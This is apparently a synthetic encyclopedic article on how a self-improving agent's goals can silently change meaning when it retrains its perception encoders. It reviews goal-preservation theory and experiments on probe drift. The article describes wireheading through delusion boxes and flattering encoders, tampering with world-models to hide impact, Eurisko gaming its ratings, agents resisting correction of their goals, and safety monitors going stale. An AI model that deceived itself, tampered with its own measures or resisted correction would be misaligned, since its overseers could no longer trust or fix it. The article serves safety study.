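# Preserving the meaning of sensory inputs when a self-improving agent rebuilds its perception modules

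## How an agent's goals depend on its perception

Preserving the meaning of sensory inputs is a problem in the theory and design of artificial agents that change their own parts. An agent here is a program that chooses actions by scoring the situations it expects them to cause. It has access to those situations only through instruments and software that turns the instruments' signals into an internal description, so the score applies to the description. If the agent or its builders replace that software with a better version, the things in the world that earn a high score can change even if the scoring rule stays the same.

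The problem would be most acute for an agent that rebuilt itself unsupervised, and no such agent exists yet. But AI systems are increasingly involved in building their successors. Of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, though the company cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed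 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

### The parts of the agent

For example, an agent might manage a vaccine store, a cold room that should stay at 4 °C. Its thermometer produces a voltage, and its camera produces a grid of pixel values. We call all these raw signals at one moment x.

The perception module, or encoder E, turns x into a representation, which is the agent's internal description of its situation. This is usually a list of numbers. Here the two numbers are the temperature error in °C (the actual temperature minus 4) and the brightness of the room.

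A reader is any component that takes the representation as input and produces a score, classification or command from it. It can be a hand-written utility function, a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an outcome), a controller that drives a motor, or a probe (a small classifier that detects one feature in a network's representation). The vaccine store's reader, U, is a single line of code, U(a, b) = −|a|. It returns minus the absolute value of the first number, so the best possible score is 0.

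The agent also needs a world-model, which predicts how the situation will change under each possible action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such models, describes the classical form as a function that maps the current state and an action to the next state. Some newer models make the prediction in a learned latent space, using numbers like those the encoder produces rather than pixels. To plan, the agent uses the world-model to predict the next representation for each possible action, scores each prediction with U, and takes the action with the highest score.

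Nothing in that loop checks the score against the actual room. The agent's effective goal, the one it pursues in the world, is U(E(x)), the reader U applied to the output of the encoder E. If a new encoder E′ replaces E, the effective goal becomes U(E′(x)). The scores stay the same only if U gives the same number for E(x) and E′(x) on every signal the agent may meet, and leaving U unchanged does not ensure that.

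### A perfect score in a warm room

Suppose the store is dark and 6 °C too warm. The encoder outputs (6, 0), which scores −6. The agent runs the cooler because the world-model predicts that some hours of cooling will lead to (0, 0), which scores 0.

The builders then retrain the encoder on more footage. The new version does better on everything they measure, but it outputs its two numbers in the opposite order. For the same store on the same evening, it gives (0, 6). U still uses the first number, so it returns 0, a perfect score, even though the room is full of spoiling vaccines.

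| State of the store | Old reading | Old score | New reading | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, 10 °C | (6, 0) | −6 | (0, 6) | 0 |
| Dark, 4 °C | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Lit (brightness 3), 4 °C | (0, 3) | 0 | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Lit (brightness 3), 10 °C | (6, 3) | −6 | (3, 6) | −3 |

With the new encoder, the agent's effective goal is to keep the room dark. It will switch off a light that someone left on, but it has no preference about the temperature, and if it has any reason to save electricity, it will stop cooling. A well-run store is dark and at 4 °C most of the time, and that state scores 0 under both encoders, so an engineer who compares the two versions on an ordinary night will find no difference. On a warm night, the new version will score higher.

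The new encoder has lost no information. It encodes the temperature error as precisely as before, but in the second position, and a translation fitted on inputs shown to both encoders could move it back.

A swap this clean is contrived, but the mechanism behind it is ordinary. Builders usually train an encoder together with the layers that use its output, and the training loss depends only on the final result. Let P be any reversible rearrangement of the numbers in the encoder's output E(x). An encoder that outputs P(E(x)), followed by a layer that first undoes P, gives the same final result as the original pair, and therefore the same loss. The loss alone does not favor one arrangement over another, so two runs from different random starting points can end up with different ones. Layers trained with the encoder adapt to its arrangement, but U did not adapt because it was not part of the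 training.

Retraining can also mix the two numbers rather than swap them. Suppose it rotates them by 45 degrees, so that the first entry becomes the temperature error minus the brightness, divided by √2. The dark store at 10 °C now scores about −4.2, which still seems to reflect the temperature. The agent can raise the score by running the cooler or, more quickly, by turning up the lights until the brightness also reads 6, so that the two terms cancel and the score is 0. Because the effective goal still depends partly on temperature, a spot check might well show the agent cooling a warm room. The fault would show only when the agent also controlled the lights.

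### Silent and loud failures

The swap and the rotation are cases of silent corruption. This is a change in what inputs count as for the components that use them, which produces no error and leaves every score looking valid. If a retrained encoder instead output three numbers when U takes two, the program would halt with a format error and someone would be notified. This is a loud failure, and in a cold room with a backup thermostat it would be little more than a nuisance.

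Some failures leave the output format valid but are still easy to catch. If the new encoder outputs absolute temperature in kelvin, the warm store reads 283 instead of 6, and the score drops to −283. A simple check on the range of scores would catch this. The swap would pass that check, because 0 and 6 are both common values for either entry.

An agent's score can change without its goal changing. If a new encoder reports the temperature error in Fahrenheit degrees instead of Celsius, an error of 6 becomes 10.8 and the score becomes −10.8. Every score is multiplied by 1.8, so the agent ranks outcomes, and gambles on outcomes, as it did before. This holds only if the score depends on temperature alone. If the score also subtracts the price of electricity, the agent with the Fahrenheit encoder is willing to pay 1.8 times as much as before to remove a Celsius degree of error.

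The world-model's prediction errors offer one chance to notice the swap. The world-model learned from readings whose second number changed when someone touched the light switch. After the swap, that number creeps upward in a dark, closed room, and any log would show the predictions going wrong. The natural response is to retrain the world-model on the new readings, after which it predicts well again and the warning disappears. Each new reading can correct the world-model's predictions, but U gets no such correction because no later reading can contradict a score. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* describes a stage at which evidence from the real environment updates the agent and its world-model together. Such evidence keeps the predictions accurate, but it can correct U only if it includes someone's judgment of how well the vaccines are doing.

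### New sensors, new encoders, new ontologies

An agent can upgrade its perception in quite different ways, which vary in what they leave intact for a repair to use.

**A new physical sensor.** The builders replace the thermometer with an infrared camera. The old encoder cannot process the camera's type of signal, so the camera needs a new encoder. U still takes the temperature error as its first input, and the room has not changed, so the room can serve as the reference. If both instruments record it for a month, every minute yields a pair of signals from the same situation. The builders have to collect these pairs before they discard the thermometer. Old recordings are of little use, because nobody can replay the thermometer's voltage through an infrared camera.

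When the agent retrains its encoder but keeps its hardware, the raw signals stay exactly the same. Any stored signal x can be run through both the old encoder E and the new encoder E′ at any time, as long as someone kept a copy of E, so matched pairs take almost no effort to produce. The new encoder also describes the same things as the old one, in this case a room's temperature and light, and only the coding differs.

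A new world-model can bring a new ontology, which is the set of states, objects and properties in which the model describes the world. De Blanc (2018), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example that could apply to the vaccine store. An agent with a classical model of physics has the goal of holding some region at a given temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it, so a utility function about their movement has nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The goal is not well defined in the new ontology, and the agent cannot plan towards it until something redefines it.

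De Blanc assumes that when an agent changes its ontology, its possible sensor signals and actions stay fixed while the states in its model of the world change. The old and new models can then be compared by the signals they predict after each action, and de Blanc uses this comparison to map new states to old ones. Applying the old utility function to the map's output gives utilities for the new states.

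Defining the goal on sensor signals may be simpler, because it avoids the translation if the signals survive. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, maximizes the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the environment, and a signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may seek to manipulate. The vaccine agent could satisfy a goal about thermometer voltages by standing the thermometer in a glass of water at 4 °C. Such a goal also fails once the hardware changes and there are no more thermometer voltages. De Blanc's own method doesn't handle this change either, because it holds the set of signals fixed. He leaves replaced sensors and motors to later extensions of the method.

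An ontological crisis in a neural network can go unnoticed, just as a swap can. In hand-written code, an undefined goal would often cause an error, since a function that looks up the speed of an atom stops when there is no atom. A learned reader multiplies whatever numbers arrive by its weights and returns a score for any list of the right length. The builders cannot count on finding the problem by inspection either. De Blanc points out that programmers will typically understand an ontology they designed, but not necessarily one that the agent learned from experience.

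In practice, these changes often happen together. A system that learns its representation and its predictions jointly replaces both whenever it retrains from scratch, so the old and new versions share only stored signals and records of actions. If the hardware changes too, they lose even those and have in common only the world itself and what people are willing to say about it.

### Why the new module should not copy the old one

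Training the new encoder until it gives the old encoder's output on every signal would rule out the swap, but it would also make the upgrade useless for the goal.

Suppose that on clear afternoons the sun heats the thermometer's casing and adds 3 °C to its reading. The store is at its target of 4 °C, but the thermometer reads 7 °C, so the old encoder gives a temperature error of 3 and the score is −3. The agent cools the store until the error is 0, which leaves it at 1 °C, close to freezing, which ruins some vaccines. A better encoder uses the camera to recognize sunlight on the casing and subtracts the 3 degrees. The score for the same signal then correctly rises from −3 to 0.

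The old encoder's first number is the true temperature error plus a mistake, m(x), which is 0 on cloudy days and 3 on sunny days. A new encoder that matches the old output everywhere also reproduces this mistake. The new encoder should instead track the true temperature error, so its first number should differ from the old one wherever m(x) is not 0.

By definition, the effective goal includes the encoder's mistakes. The old agent's effective goal was to bring the thermometer to 4 °C, even when sunlight raised the reading. An agent upgraded to preserve that goal perfectly would still overcool the store every clear afternoon. The upgrade should instead preserve the goal the builders had in mind. The old encoder provides good evidence of that goal on cloudy days, but poor evidence when the sky is clear.

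If disagreement is allowed, somebody has to judge it. The swap, which ruined the goal, raised a score from −6 to 0, and the sunlight correction, which improved the goal, raised one from −3 to 0. Nobody could tell from these scores alone which change was the improvement, but they could by checking a second thermometer kept out of the sun.

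## Why an agent that wants to keep its goals may still lose their meaning

In the vaccine store, the builders chose the new encoder and missed the fault. An agent that rebuilt itself would make that choice alone. It might seem to have a better reason to choose carefully, because if its goal is to keep the vaccines cold, an upgrade that lets them spoil is bad by the agent's own standard.

### The argument for goal preservation

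The best-known version of this reasoning is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that almost any sufficiently advanced system will protect its utility function from modification and its means of measuring utility from corruption. These tendencies follow from having a goal at all, so nobody has to program them in.

Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk on the paper, that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, which can include changing its own software or hardware. A faster algorithm would help the system for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and might be a disaster by the standard of its present goals. For example, an agent that loves books could end up burning them. The system will therefore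 study its own design closely before it changes anything. It will also write its goals down explicitly, because future versions will modify themselves too, and can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a utility function that always returns zero. Storing the function could take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might change its utility function to value revenge and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. He considers all three cases odd. None of them involves a utility function that stays the same while the meaning of its inputs changes.

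An agent can easily miss that case if it thinks of its goal as a piece of code. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system and expects systems to store their data redundantly and with error detection. The vaccine agent could keep a hundred copies of U(a, b) = −|a| and compare them every second, but they would all still match after the swap.

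### Three ways to value one's own future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way.

At each step in the model, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives from outside at that step. The agent's belief ρ gives the probability of each possible next percept after any history of actions and percepts. Its utility function u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes the expected weighted sum of these numbers, where each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The sum is at most 1/(1 − γ).

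Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving every action two parts. One part affects the world, for example by running the cooler, and the other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In the policy version of the model, the agent picks its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. In the utility version, it picks its next utility function, which its successor then acts to maximize. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but a proof of safety then also covers agents with fewer options.

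A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The paper's example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and discovers an interface bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function return 1 for everything. Typing that command is an optimal move for a hedonistic agent, because it guarantees the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) whatever happens on the board.

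An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but predicts its own behavior as if its current policy will not change. It expects the same future whether or not it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build this kind of agent.

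A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The belief ρ gives every percept a probability above zero, so a policy that would act worse after any possible percept has a lower expected value, and an optimal agent would keep its old policy instead. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

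The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also has a drawback, because a realistic agent resists every change to its utility function that would leave the agent worse off by its current function, including corrections by builders who specified that function wrongly.

### Perception and the theorem

The proof assumes that the belief and all utility functions are "modification-independent" (Assumption 8), meaning that they give the same answer if every record of self-modification is deleted from the history. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity, so that the percepts cannot depend on what the agent does to itself. Replacing the encoder can create that dependence. They also warn that the theorem does not stop the chess program from tampering with the chessboard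 software so that it reports wins, because the theorem protects the utility function but not its inputs.

Whether the theorem covers an encoder upgrade depends on what counts as the percept. If the percept is the encoder's output, such as (6, 0), a new encoder changes the percepts that the same room produces. An agent whose beliefs ignore this change will make wrong predictions, which violates Assumption 8, so the theorem does not apply. If the percept is the raw signal x, the encoder E is part of the utility function U(E(x)). Replacing E then modifies the utility function, which the theorem covers, and a realistic agent will refuse. But it will also preserve the old encoder's mistakes, because they are part of U(E(x)).

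Suppose the cooler can lower the store's temperature by 2 °C an hour, and the agent adds up the scores it gets at the end of each of the next four hours. On a warm night, the dark store is at 10 °C, and the agent can install the swapped encoder. On a sunny afternoon, the store is at 4 °C but the thermometer reads 7 °C, and the agent can install the encoder that corrects for sunlight.

| Choice | What happens to the store | Total by the old encoder | Total by the encoder then in use |
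|---|---|---|---|
| Warm night, keep the old encoder | Cools from 10 °C to 4 °C | −6 | −6 |
| Warm night, install the swapped encoder | Stays at 10 °C | −24 | 0 |
| Sunny afternoon, keep the old encoder | Cools from 4 °C to 1 °C | −1 | −1 |
| Sunny afternoon, install the corrected encoder | Stays at 4 °C | −12 | 0 |

An agent that judges by the old encoder refuses both upgrades and keeps overcooling the vaccines in sunny weather. An agent that judges by whichever encoder is in use accepts both and lets the vaccines spoil on warm nights. This second agent is in effect hedonistic, because it can choose the readings that U will receive. It looks realistic because it never changes U and correctly predicts its own future behavior.

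The agent that judges by the old encoder at least keeps its goal on the warm night, but only if it calculates the −24 correctly. To do that, it must predict what signals the room will produce, how the new encoder will read them, and how its successor will respond. The second prediction is the hard one, because a retrained network comes with no description of what its outputs mean. An agent that assumes both encoders give the same readings will expect −6 from either choice. It will then be as indifferent as the ignorant agent, and if the new encoder uses slightly less electricity, the agent will install it.

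The agent could test the new encoder on recorded signals before installing it. But the better it has managed the vaccines, the fewer recordings it has of a warm store, which is the state in which the swap does harm. Once it has installed the new encoder, its successor will score a warm store at 0 and have no reason to switch back.

### One mistake or many

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent optimizes perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed this assumption in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* and found that different kinds of imperfection have very different consequences.

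An agent that optimizes imperfectly may choose actions whose expected value, measured from today, falls short of the best by up to ε. Because the agent discounts the future by a factor of γ per step, a loss of δ at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) × δ. It can therefore accept a modification that does great damage later and still be within ε of the best choice now. After t − 1 further steps, the shortfall in the value it can still collect may have grown to ε/γ^(t−1), up to the most it could lose.

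With γ = 0.99, the agent can collect at most 100. If ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that maximum, the shortfall can reach about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and the full 100 after about 920. The shortfall grows faster with heavier discounting.

The other kind is imperfect knowledge, where the agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. This agent can also lose value, but its worst-case loss does not grow over time, because it judges every modification by the same slightly wrong standard and never adopts one that looks worse by that standard. If the utility function is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. The loss can still be huge. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01 at every step, the bound is 99.5 out of 100, and in some cases the agent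 loses at least half of that. These figures are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent may do better.

The bounds that Tětek and colleagues derive for agents with imperfect knowledge do not directly cover a misjudged encoder upgrade. An agent that misjudges an upgrade is wrong about how the new encoder represents the room. Their analysis assumes modification-independence and covers only wrong beliefs about the environment, not wrong beliefs about what a modification does to the agent's own readings. The effect of a misjudged upgrade seems to depend on how many upgrades there are.

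If an agent makes one bad upgrade and then stops, its successor has a fixed but wrong effective goal, U(E′(x)), like an agent with a slightly wrong utility function. The loss does not grow, and its bound depends on the largest gap between the old and new scores. The bound is small for a small calibration error, but the swap can make the gap as wide as the whole range of scores, which leaves the bound uninformative.

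A long series of upgrades is worse if each version judges the next by its own encoder. Suppose every upgrade rotates the two numbers by 1 degree. For a dark store at 10 °C, the scores of neighboring versions never differ by more than about 0.1, so each version could reasonably accept the next as a near-perfect copy. After 90 upgrades, the score has risen from −6 to 0, and the agent responds only to brightness. This decay happens because the standard changes with each version, while the exponential kind comes from discounting. The practical result is similar, since errors small enough to tolerate at every step add up to the loss of the goal. If the agent had kept its original encoder and compared every candidate with it, it would have found a difference of 0.8 by the 30th version.

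### Encoders that flatter

In all these cases the agent loses its goal by accident, and better predictions would have prevented the loss. But if an agent judges outcomes by whichever encoder is in use, better predictions make the problem worse, because they help it find encoders that give high scores even when it has achieved nothing.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau described this temptation in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a hypothetical device, the delusion box. Every observation passes through the box on its way from the environment to the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent can program it to replace them with anything the agent chooses.

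Ring and Orseau considered how four idealized agents, all based on AIXI, would use a box that lets them rewrite their own observations. A reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a reward as part of each observation, will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 once it is sure enough that such a box exists. If it would otherwise earn an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is some pattern of observations, will have the box produce the pattern if that is quicker than achieving it without the box. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. But it would manage a vaccine store poorly, since nothing in its goal favors keeping the vaccines cold.

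Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and their agents are too powerful for any computer to run. But the same mechanism applies to encoders. If d is the program in the box, the agent's encoder receives d(x) instead of x. An agent that can choose its next encoder can get the same effect without the box by choosing E′(x) = E(d(x)). Upgrading an encoder is also much more ordinary than building a device to deceive oneself, and it can bring real improvements along with the self-deception.

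An agent can lose the meaning of its goals even without planning to cheat. Suppose the vaccine agent trains twenty candidate encoders, runs them all on last month's recordings, and installs the one with the highest average score. The recorded temperatures are fixed, so a candidate can score higher only by encoding them differently. The procedure therefore favors encoders that make a warm store look cooler.

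Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes similar behavior in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule partly by how often it had contributed to good results. One rule that emerged did nothing except search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. The rule corrupted the records used to calculate ratings without changing the rating method. Lenat dealt with Eurisko's tampering by moving the code for its reward function out of its reach, which protects that code but not the inputs it receives.

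Goals about percepts need no translation when the agent's ontology changes, because they don't refer to the world. For the same reason, false inputs can satisfy them. A faked temperature reading, for example, meets such a goal as well as a real reading from a cold store.

### Goals about the modeled world

Omohundro responds to this temptation by writing the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. His example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. The robot can increase the number directly if its goal is to make the register as large as possible, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win games.

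But an agent can refer to the world only through its world-model, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposes defining the goal in terms of that model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he argues that such model-based utility functions can avoid self-delusion. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the model's contents. Suppose the vaccine agent considers standing its thermometer in a glass of water at 4 °C. Its model predicts that the thermometer will read 4 °C and the room will stay at 10 °C. The goal is about the room, so the plan scores −6 for every hour.

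An agent using this approach can also make the right choice in both halves of the table. If its model represents the room's temperature separately from the thermometer's reading, and includes the effect of sunlight on the casing, the agent can score each choice by the room temperatures it predicts. On the warm night, keeping the old encoder scores −6 and swapping scores −24, so the agent refuses the swap. On the sunny afternoon, the old encoder would take the store down to 1 °C, for a total of −11. The corrected encoder would keep the store at 4 °C, for a total of 0, so the agent accepts the swap.

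Model-based utility removes much of an agent's incentive to delude itself, but the agent can still fail by accident if its model is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard treats this as a simpler kind of failure than self-delusion, and for a fixed agent it is. For an agent that keeps replacing its encoder, however, it brings back the original problem, because the model's estimate of the room comes from the encoder. An upgrade that the agent has misjudged will corrupt that estimate, and with it any goal about the modeled room.

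The builders also have to find the room's temperature among the model's variables before they can write a goal about it. Hibbard expects future systems to learn models more complex than the ones in human minds, and warns that this will make it hard to design safeguards into them. The goal is also vulnerable to ontological crises again, because it refers to the contents of a model and needs a translation, such as de Blanc's, when a new model replaces that one.

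An agent may tamper with its own world-model. Naiff and Goel (2023) raise this concern in *Low-impact agency* about agents that are penalized for changing the world too much. Such an agent has to estimate its impact with its own world-model, so they argue that it has an incentive to alter the model until its actions appear to change very little. Yampolskiy similarly thinks a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose to disable part of its reward mechanism. He regards the whole problem as unsolved for capable self-improving systems, although many others expect such systems to leave their rewards alone.

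Both warnings apply most clearly to an agent that evaluates its plans with the model it will have later. An agent that evaluates them with its present model extends the realistic agent's protection to the model itself. It can foresee that a doctored model would lead its successor to cause great changes without registering them, and it counts the penalty for those changes against the tampering.

Naiff and Goel also think the incentive to tamper is stronger for world-models than for rewards, because changing the model also helps an agent achieve things in the real world. Judging changes by the present model does not remove this concern. An agent that never revised its model would avoid this problem but learn nothing, so it has to accept some revisions and judge them with the model they are meant to improve. If the vaccine agent does not yet know that the sun heats the thermometer's casing,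 its present model predicts that the corrected encoder will leave the store 3 °C too warm every clear afternoon, and the agent will reject the correction.

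## What retraining a network does to the components that read it

An agent considering a new encoder has to predict how that encoder will represent its situation. A few experiments on neural networks give some idea of how wrong such a prediction can be, because they test what retraining a network does to the components that read it. In most of these experiments, researchers fit a probe to one version of a network, freeze the probe, and apply it to a later version. Like U in the vaccine store, the frozen probe computes a score from whatever numbers it receives.

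### Why nothing holds the code in place

Different arrangements of an encoder's output can give the same training loss, so networks trained from different random starting points end up with different codes. But this doesn't explain why further training would change a code that already works.

One cause is noise. Every training step uses a small random batch of examples, so each update combines the average direction of improvement with a random error. Later updates tend to reverse changes to the code that raise the loss, but nothing reverses changes that leave the loss the same, so those changes add up like the steps of a random walk.

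In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of wandering. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still interpret one that appeared earlier in a sequence. Their representation of the deleted rules broke down only after that.

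The change in behavior and the loss of the representation depend differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. With Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, t updates in a consistent direction move a parameter by about ηt, while t updates in random directions move it by about η√t. Moving a parameter a given distance therefore takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η if their direction is consistent and 1/η² if it is random. A learning rate ten times lower should delay a directed change tenfold and a random one a hundredfold. Across three learning rates, the number of updates before behavior changed scaled as 1/η, and the number before the representation was lost scaled as 1/η².

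Luo and colleagues also modified the loss so that it stopped pushing against the deleted rules once they became unlikely enough. The representation still decayed on the same schedule, so they conclude that the average update neither damages nor protects the representation. A model trained on English and French and then on English alone went through the same two stages. It had stopped writing French well before the 100th step, and its representation of French degraded only after that.

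These experiments track information that the training no longer needs. Information still in use is better protected, because the loss rises if it disappears. But its encoding can still change as long as the layers that use it adjust at the same pace. A frozen probe can't adjust, so it may no longer read the information correctly.

### How quickly outside readers fail

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to partly trained networks and then kept training the networks. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes' performance had fallen to near chance in all three runs. Probes fitted to one network and applied to another with a different random starting point performed at chance in all six pairings.

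The retrained network still contained the information the old probes used. Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of the network, collected about 7,000 pairs of activations (the numbers inside the network), and fitted an affine map from the new activations to the old ones. Such a map multiplies each list of numbers by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. The fitting required no labels saying what the inputs meant. Applying the map to the new activations restored the old probes' original performance in all nine cases.

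Dingeto then tried more restricted maps on three of the pairs. The rank of a change is the number of independent directions it affects, and changes of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. A pure rotation recovered about half, and adding a non-rotational change of rank 16 to 64 recovered nearly all of it. Two of the three pairs were networks from different starting points, so the estimate of one half rests on only one case of a network drifting from its earlier version. Still, the result suggests that the 45-degree rotation in the vaccine store example was too simple. A rotation preserves all distances, whereas the remaining change stretches some directions relative to others. An agent corrected only for the rotation could therefore keep the right concerns but give them the wrong relative weights.

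Dingeto's networks were small, with at most 160 million parameters. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) studied the same question on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, finished language models with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Across different layers, updates and training samples, Duan ran 2,520 tests of a frozen probe on an updated model.

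The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of probes. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a narrower set of data, caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of cases and left 13.75% of the probes below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

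Duan found a milder version of the same drift. The typical loss after fine-tuning was about 0.04 to 0.06, far less than a fall to chance. New probes trained on the updated models again recovered most of the loss, with a median of 98%. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes went stale, and label-free maps repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its loss or got back above 0.70. Maps fitted on deliberately mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on knowing which activations came from the same input.

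Some probes lose little performance when the network they read is retrained. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to a chat model and a distilled model derived from each. Developers had trained the distilled models on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test, and several probes improved.

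The geometry of a linear probe helps explain this. The probe's score is w·x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The score changes only when x moves along w, and x has several thousand numbers, so it can move in many other directions. If the direction separating two classes turned by 30 degrees and nothing else changed, and the classes formed round clouds of equal size, the probe should keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the angles predicted in every case. Tsatsos also measured directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Most turned by similar amounts, as expected if nothing in the training held any of them in place.

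These findings conflict less than they seem to. Duan's probes for requests that should be refused used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's, and they were the most robust of the four kinds, with large drops in only 8% of tests, compared with 57% for the probes for personal information. How well a reader works after retraining therefore depends heavily on what it reads, and an agent's designers could not infer that one reader still works because another does.

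The type of training also affects how much a representation changes. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning mixed the entries of the representation together and degraded a probe that sorted news stories by topic. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved both the entries and the probe, with noticeable drift only after prolonged training. The supervised example was a smaller distilled model from the same series as one of Tsatsos's models. A similar retraining recipe therefore damaged the probe for news topics but not Tsatsos's probe for harm.

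Components that read a network can also work less well after reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model as it learned from a reward for coding. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at every stage fell only to 0.792.

### Moved, lost or shifted

An old probe may fail on a new network because of any of three changes, each of which needs a different repair. A researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the old probe still ranks cases correctly, whether its classifications at the old threshold are still right, and whether a new probe trained on labeled examples from the new network succeeds.

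| What happened to the information | Old probe's ranking | Old probe's verdicts | Fresh probe | Example in the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Poor | Wrong | Succeeds | The temperature error is now the second number |
| Lost | Poor | Wrong | Fails | Neither number depends on the temperature |
| Shifted across a threshold | Good | Wrong | Succeeds | The first number reads 5 °C too low |

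The shift in the example would be serious for the agent. It preserves the ranking, since a store at 10 °C still reads warmer than one at 4 °C. But U gives its best score when the first number is 0, which now happens at 9 °C, so the agent will hold the store at that temperature.

Dingeto produced a clear case of lost information by training a network to bring its activations closer to a reconstruction of them. Fresh probes could no longer read details that earlier probes had found, but the network predicted text as well as before, so an engineer watching only the prediction loss would have missed the problem. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a network with extra layers that kept certain words readable from its activations, then removed those layers and continued training. Fresh probes identified the correct word among 64 in 99% of cases before this further training, 32% after 250 steps,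 and 17% after 2,000 steps, which was close to the level of a network that had never had the extra layers.

A single update can both move and destroy information. In the coding experiment, the frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refitted one 0.072, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. According to the paper, these figures do not show that the recovered half came from movement and the rest from destruction. A linear probe's failure shows only that the information is no longer available in linear form, and a more complex reader might still find it.

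A successful fresh probe can mislead in the other direction, because it may have learned a different cue that happens to match the labels. Tsatsos compared the harm probes with a classifier given only the text of each prompt. On prompts that used alarming words for both harmful and harmless purposes, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second set of prompts, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model. The probes were partly detecting how alarming a request looked.

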